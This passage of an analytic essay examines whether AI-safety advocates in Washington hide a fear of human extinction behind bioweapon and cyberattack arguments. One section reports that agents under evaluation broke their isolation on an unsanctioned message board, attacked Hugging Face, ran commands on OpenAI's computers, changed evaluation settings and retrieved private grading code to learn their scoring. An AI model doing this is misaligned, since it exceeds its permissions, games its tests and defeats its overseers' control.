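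ControlAI also uses the language of security, and more than 110 British lawmakers have joined its campaign to recognise superintelligence as a national security threat. It uses this language alongside warnings of extinction, telling the same lawmakers that superintelligence could kill everyone.

ControlAI says that when it started, virtually no one was bringing the extinction risk from superintelligence directly to lawmakers, which supports the critics. The claim flatters ControlAI and is too sweeping for Washington, because the Center for AI Policy had been at work for well over a year by December 2024, when ControlAI's reported results begin. It may be closer to the truth about the word "extinction". When Green-Lowe described the Center for AI Policy's meetings, he wrote of "catastrophic risks", which a staffer could easily take to mean something short of extinction.

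The two groups also give different accounts of how politicians react. ControlAI says it often meets lawmakers who have never heard of the danger but leave supporting its campaign. But its success rate of about one in two is for Britain, and it gives no figure for Congress. The blank stares Green-Lowe described may still be the better guide to how a congressional office would have responded to a proposed ban in 2024.

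In 2026 advocates also took their warnings about extinction to the public. A Washington Post story, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer in April, called this a shift in strategy after a decade in which wealthy donors had spent hundreds of millions of dollars urging elite institutions to take existential risk seriously. The Future of Life Institute had funded 30 media projects since 2025. ControlAI sponsored an episode of the YouTube series SciShow that drew 1.8 million views. Some videos these groups back leave out the direst forecasts and explain, for instance, how quickly AI is improving.

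The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who work on AI safety, found that the public ranks existential risk lowest among its concerns about AI, behind lost jobs and the effect on human relationships. Advocates who cared only about popularity would have talked about jobs, so their choice of message suggests they had other reasons for it.

Jeffrey Ladish, whose nonprofit Palisade Research studies how AI can evade human control, appeared with Senator Bernie Sanders in a viral video about the threat of superhuman AI. Videos are weaker evidence of what a group says in a Senate office, though the audiences overlap.

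Even so, some people thought the subject had gone away. The introduction to a March 2026 podcast episode, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?*, mentioned the warnings of a few years earlier and said that "we just stopped talking about the end of the world". It was describing public conversation rather than lobbying, and it named Soares as the exception. Still, the charge against the advocates would have sounded plausible to anyone who shared that impression.

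### September 2026 and after

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had quit Anthropic after four months and given up his equity, posted on X that the people building AI earnestly believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly backed him. Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at more than 10% and said Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control.

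According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, Coxon's post drew more than 110 million views. Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board that week, wrote that without more robust alignment he expected people to lose control of superintelligence permanently, and that "most people could die", which falls short of extinction.

These were AI researchers speaking in public, so their posts are weak evidence of what lobbyists had been telling Congress. Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public, and many people read Hubinger's post as fear marketing. That explanation doesn't fit Coxon well, because he had given up his stake.

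By one count, 39 members of Congress, 18 of them Republicans, had already publicly discussed loss of control or human-level AI by mid-2026, up from a handful in early 2023. After Coxon's post, dozens of lawmakers, most of them Democrats, called for urgent action, Solender (2026) reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*. Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, asked for a special session on AI, and Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, proposed a bipartisan select committee.

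Representative Lieu had told Politico in 2024 that fear of advanced models was not enough to justify a law, but he was now promoting a bill, written with the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran, to make developers build a "kill switch" into any AI system. A kill switch is a remedy for loss of control and would be much less useful against a terrorist who had already got what he needed from a chatbot. Moran was more cautious in public, writing that "we need AI to flourish".

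Republican leaders, who controlled both chambers, gave no sign of urgency. Some Democrats were unpersuaded too. The senior Democrat on one committee told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong, and that people who came with such extreme predictions usually damaged their own credibility. This lawmaker had no donors to impress, and the comment implies that people had been making such predictions to Congress before September.

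The left-wing press was split. On 9 September Common Dreams' *'This Is an Emergency'* (2026) covered criticism of Congress for ignoring the warnings. Six days later Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, asked why Democrats were panicking when they could use existing laws. They suspected the real reason for a slowdown might be the finances of Anthropic and OpenAI, which were spending their investors' money quickly.

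The Trump administration attacked the effective altruism movement directly. In mid-September, the Department of War posted "Americanism, not effective altruism". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused effective altruists of "sanctimonious rhetoric", and the Pentagon's research chief, Emil Michael, called their ideology dangerous, according to Forlini (2026), in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*. Trump rejected an international slowdown. His officials accused effective altruists of spreading fear that AI will end humanity, which is odd if, as reported, advocates had stopped mentioning that risk. Forlini also cites a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity.

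Later that month Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. By Green-Lowe's account, proposing such a ban two years earlier would have ended the meeting. ControlAI had been asking congressional offices for a ban since mid-2025, though it is unclear whether any advocacy group helped write this bill.

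In November Casar said a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, was a priority for the next Congress. Sanders called AI a "national emergency" in a Senate speech in early December and again demanded a pause and a ban, Newsweek reported in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (December 2026). As of 5 December, the act had not become law.

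## Whether the bioweapons and cyber arguments hide a fear of extinction

Critics who say that advocates conceal a fear of extinction need four claims to be true of the same people:

1. Their main fear is that AI will escape human control and kill everyone.
2. In Washington they lead with bioweapons and cyberattacks.
3. They do this because those dangers persuade people, and not because they believe in them.
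4. Lawmakers end up with a false idea of what they are voting for.

The charge that bioweapons and cyber arguments hide a fear of extinction does not fit ControlAI, which warns lawmakers directly about extinction. The Center for AI Policy raised pathogens and loss of control together. CivAI led with a bioweapon demonstration, so whether the charge is true of a group like that depends on what its staff believe and whether they misled anyone.

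### What the advocates fear

The advocates have different main fears. Someone who talks about bioweapons is hiding nothing if they worry more about pandemics than about AI doom, or if they think, as Toby Ord does, that an engineered pandemic could wipe out humanity. A study since published in The Lancet similarly counted malicious use of AI as an extinction threat this century, though an unlikely one, according to Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* (October 2026).

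Bordelon's reporting also weakens the charge. In *DC vs. Silicon Valley* he relied on some hostile sources, one of whom called the movement's spread through Washington "an epic infiltration". Yet he described effective altruists as fixated on AI-made bioweapons, and people rarely become fixated on a risk they raise only to hide another concern.

Soares provides the best evidence that these arguments hide a fear of extinction, because he watched friends in policy promote worries about bioterrorism. If he read their motives correctly, the claim is true of those friends, but it is unclear how many of them there were.

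### What the message tests found

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and prominent opponent of restrictions on AI development, suspects a more organised effort. In his letter *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, he says he respects the honesty of people who sincerely fear extinction, though he deeply disagrees with them. He objects to organisations that survey the public to find whatever message will turn people against AI. When they make a new argument, he asks whether their position is consistent or they are promoting whatever seems likely to sway people at the time.

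Ng was referring to a randomised, preregistered experiment by Social Change Lab, a British group that studies social movements. The group had 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI and measured how willing they were to act. In the results, published in March 2026, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58 and damage to relationships 38, while human extinction came last with 14. Because the top harm scored exactly 100, the index seems to score the harms relative to each other, so a score of 14 does not mean that 14% of people would act against extinction. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

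The communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt wrote in her newsletter, *AI PANIC*, that the study gave insight into "an important shift in AI doomers' messaging". The study does show that people sympathetic to regulation were looking for better messages, and they were fairly open about it. Social Change Lab had sought money for such experiments on a public fundraising site, where it promised to publish everything and budgeted for a workshop with campaigners. It also conceded that results might not hold outside an experiment.

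But Ng's list of messages that worked does not include bioweapons or cyberattacks. It consists of AI-enabled warfare, the environment, lost jobs and harm to children. An advocate who chose topics based only on these results would talk to Congress about data centres and water. Some advocates ignored the results. In April, The Philadelphia Inquirer described a gathering in Berkeley, California, where video creators got advice on spreading the message that rogue AI could wipe out humankind.

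Trippenbach and colleagues come closer to stating the strategy that critics suspect. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), they list catastrophic damage, loss of control and human extinction among AI's risks. After finding that existential risk was the weakest message in a survey of 1,063 people, they recommend mobilising the public through everyday concerns such as work, relationships and mental health, as a route to wider rules. They openly propose leading with something other than the gravest danger, but their proposal is about mobilising the public, and it emphasises near-term harms instead.

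In July and August, the opinion-research firm Engagious tested a script about AI on groups of conservative and liberal men and women, according to its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026). The script began with jobs, data centres and harm to children, then went on to catastrophic misuse and AI as a threat to humans. The firm wanted to earn credibility on familiar problems so that it could then raise catastrophic risks. This order is calculated to persuade, but it does tell listeners about the larger fear.

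### Whether the concrete dangers are real

If chatbots could not help anyone make a weapon, it would be harder to believe that advocates who warn of the danger are sincere. In 2023 Deborah Raji objected that the alarming findings about AI and bioweapons amounted to information anyone could get from a search engine. This was a good objection at the time, because a chatbot that only repeats what is in a textbook adds no danger beyond what the textbook already poses.

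Researchers can test her point with a human uplift study. They usually assign people at random to work with either an AI model or ordinary resources such as the internet, then compare how well each group performs to measure what the AI contributed. These trials are hard to interpret in biology, partly because models change so quickly that a result may apply to a system nobody uses any more.

The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, considers the most immediate misuse risk from AI in biology to be that it lowers the barriers to misuse. It says language models and open biological tools can help people search the literature, reason through protocols and troubleshoot. A search engine could already help with the literature, but it is less useful for troubleshooting because a novice whose experiment has failed may not know what to search for.

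In 2025 several developers added safeguards because they could not rule out that their models would give novices meaningful help, so Raji's objection no longer settles the matter. *AI fears hasten calls for regulation* (Gonzalez, 2026) reported Anthropic's disclosure in September 2026 that "threat actors" had used its models to try to develop bioweapons. This shows that some people want such help, but not that the models brought any of them close to a working weapon.

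The evidence on cyberattacks is stronger, because AI agents have now broken into a real company. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored.

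On 19 July, five agents also ran commands on OpenAI's own research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code, according to a company statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (November 2026). OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". California sued the company in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (November 2026).

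This incident was a cyberattack by AI systems acting against their developer's intentions, which is hard to reconcile with a theory that advocates use cyber risk as a respectable topic to hide their fear of losing control of AI. It fell short of full loss of control, since it ended and people could investigate it. An agent's attempt to find out how its test is marked also doesn't suggest that it aims to kill people. But an advocate who describes the break-in to a senator gives evidence for both fears, even if he or she mentions only one.

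Engagious found that it had that effect on listeners. In July the firm's script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as reasons to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August the firm told the Hugging Face story instead, and participants who had considered catastrophe conjecture began to find it plausible. Most had never heard of the incident. The firm changed other parts of the script between rounds and ran only a few focus groups, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

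### When silence would mislead a lawmaker

Lobbyists routinely lead with the argument they expect a particular office to like, and congressional staff know this. Advocates who leave out their fear of extinction seriously deceive a lawmaker if knowing about it would have changed the lawmaker's vote. Whether it would have changed the vote depends on the rule being proposed.

One measure in Engagious' script is a law requiring the Department of Energy to test powerful AI models before release. A senator might support it because she fears terrorists, while the advocate who briefed her is more afraid of AI escaping control but has kept quiet about it. Government testers could use the same laboratory to check whether a model gives dangerous help with pathogens and whether it tries to evade its monitors. The senator would get the protection she voted for, at roughly the cost she expected. She might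 be annoyed to learn what the advocate was thinking, but she would have little reason to change her vote.

The focus groups give this some support. In the July round, participants backed all six measures Engagious put to them, including this one, whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks.

An advocate who stays silent about extinction could still end up with a law that doesn't address it. A bill written only with terrorists in mind might require tests for biology and hacking but not for loss of control. It would also schedule the tests at the wrong time by tying them to release. A terrorist can't use an unreleased model, but the Hugging Face attack happened during an evaluation. Someone who fears that a model will escape therefore needs rules for what happens inside the company, and will struggle to justify them without mentioning escape.

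The case is different if the same advocate asks the senator to support a ban on superintelligence and talks only about bioterrorism. The ban would not remove any existing chatbot that might help a novice make a bioweapon, and it would forbid future systems that might find new medicines. If terrorism were the only worry, checks on people who buy synthetic DNA would be cheaper and more direct. The senator would be giving up a great deal for a reason that does not justify it, and she could fairly say that the advocate had deceived her.

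ControlAI asks for a ban, the most drastic proposal, and openly gives extinction as its reason. Limits on open-source models are a less clear case. Fear of a terrible attack and fear of extinction can both justify them, but the limits fall heavily on academics and small companies, and a senator might reasonably weigh that burden differently depending on which of the two she was trying to prevent.

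### The charges of distraction and regulatory capture

Researchers and writers concerned with near-term harms often object to the whole subject of catastrophe, however advocates present it. Nature's editors did so in 2023, when they called narratives about existential risk fearmongering and "not constructive" (quoted in *Big bang, low bar*). Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argued that talk of existential risk is "highly convenient" for companies whatever their executives believe. She noted that the warnings of September 2026 arrived just as opposition to data centres was growing across party lines. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2026), scholars of data ethics and regulation, wrote in *Expert Comment* that the public should demand more than promises of economic growth from companies issuing such warnings.

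Talking about bioweapons instead of extinction would not satisfy these critics. Their complaint is stronger than the charge of concealment because it does not depend on any advocate being insincere.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the distraction claim in three experiments with 10,800 people, mostly American and the rest British. Some participants read five news headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as an existential threat. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. All participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were and how much they would matter.

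The existential headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which participants rated as more likely than existential ones throughout. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this result was of borderline statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. The third and largest experiment found no such effect.

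We can't conclude much about Congress from this evidence. A survey participant can worry about both bias and extinction, but a committee that holds only one AI hearing in the spring and devotes it to pathogens doesn't get to hiring software. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the experiments don't show how existential narratives affect institutions' agendas, funding and regulation. Lawmakers also answer to staff, party leaders and lobbyists, and few researchers have studied their views. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) found only one earlier study of American policymakers' opinions on AI, which surveyed local officials.

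*Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* describes the closest experiment on legislators, though it used other arguments. Researchers worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices. According to their summary (LSE, 2024), stories engaged legislators as well as expert information did, and ethical harms interested them as much as economic competitiveness, in both parties. Nobody seems to have tested briefing some congressional offices on extinction and others on bioweapons.

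In *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, written for the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Wiblin (2026) says politicians are especially scared of being blamed for a disaster they had been warned about. If he is right, what persuades voters may still eventually influence lawmakers in Washington, though indirectly.

Critics who allege regulatory capture say that companies exaggerate danger to win rules that only they can afford to follow. Scott Alexander, a blogger sympathetic to the safety movement, replied in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (October 2026) that such a plot would be "incredibly dumb". He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company ties. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power for humanity. He adds that company leaders held these fears before they had companies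 to protect. Amodei, for example, did not work in technology in 2013, when he was debating the risk from superintelligence with Yudkowsky.

This is persuasive evidence that the fear is real, but not that the resulting rules are fair, because a sincere person can still support a rule that happens to protect their employer. According to Undark, a law professor who knows many signatories of the 2023 extinction statement believes most of them are genuinely worried, but also sees market forces behind the statement.

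Critics who allege capture think the advocates' fear of extinction is fake, while those who allege concealment think it is real but hidden. Alexander's evidence that the fear is real helps the advocates against the first charge but also supports the premise of the second.

The bioweapons argument may also be more useful to large companies than the extinction argument. Worry about terrorists leads naturally to limits on models that anyone can download, and those models compete with the companies' paid products. Ng accuses big AI companies of calling AI dangerous in order to get such limits. Warnings of extinction lead more naturally to limits on the most advanced models, which the same companies build.

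### The case for candour

Soares and Yudkowsky object to the concrete arguments from the opposite direction. They want advocates to talk about extinction, and Soares gives four reasons.

His first argument is about honesty. People who argue from a danger they consider secondary tend to make slightly inconsistent arguments, and listeners notice. A staffer who hears that terrorists are the problem and a ban on superintelligence is the solution may conclude that the advocate is confused or hiding something.

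Next, he says that evasion is unnecessary, because frank conversations with officials have gone better than attempts to redirect them to topics such as deepfakes. He also argues that the remedies for such problems are mostly different from those for superintelligence. He accepts that they overlap somewhat, and that advocates can gain support by pointing this out, but he thinks it extremely unlikely that governments will respond adequately to superintelligence by accident while addressing something else. Finally, he believes there may be too little time to lead people gradually from familiar problems to the one that worries him.

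The argument about remedies is the most convincing of the four, and the comparison of testing with a ban supports it. His claim about reception is harder to assess because it rests on his own meetings, and he admits he has no expertise in politics. Officials who agree to have dinner with someone who wrote a book on extinction are also probably more receptive than most. Green-Lowe's staff, by contrast, got blank stares when they raised a ban or pause.

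Timing may explain part of the difference. Fortune (2026) argued that politicians had long been unable to say safely that AI could cause extinction, and that the claim was largely absent from the Senate floor until Coxon's resignation in September 2026. An advocate who avoided mentioning extinction in 2024 may have judged the audience correctly, but doing so would be harder to justify now.

Advocates can speak openly about extinction and still be taken seriously by people who doubt it will happen. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, read an advance copy of the book by Soares and Yudkowsky. He remained sceptical that AI development was heading towards human extinction, but thought their proposals deserved serious consideration.
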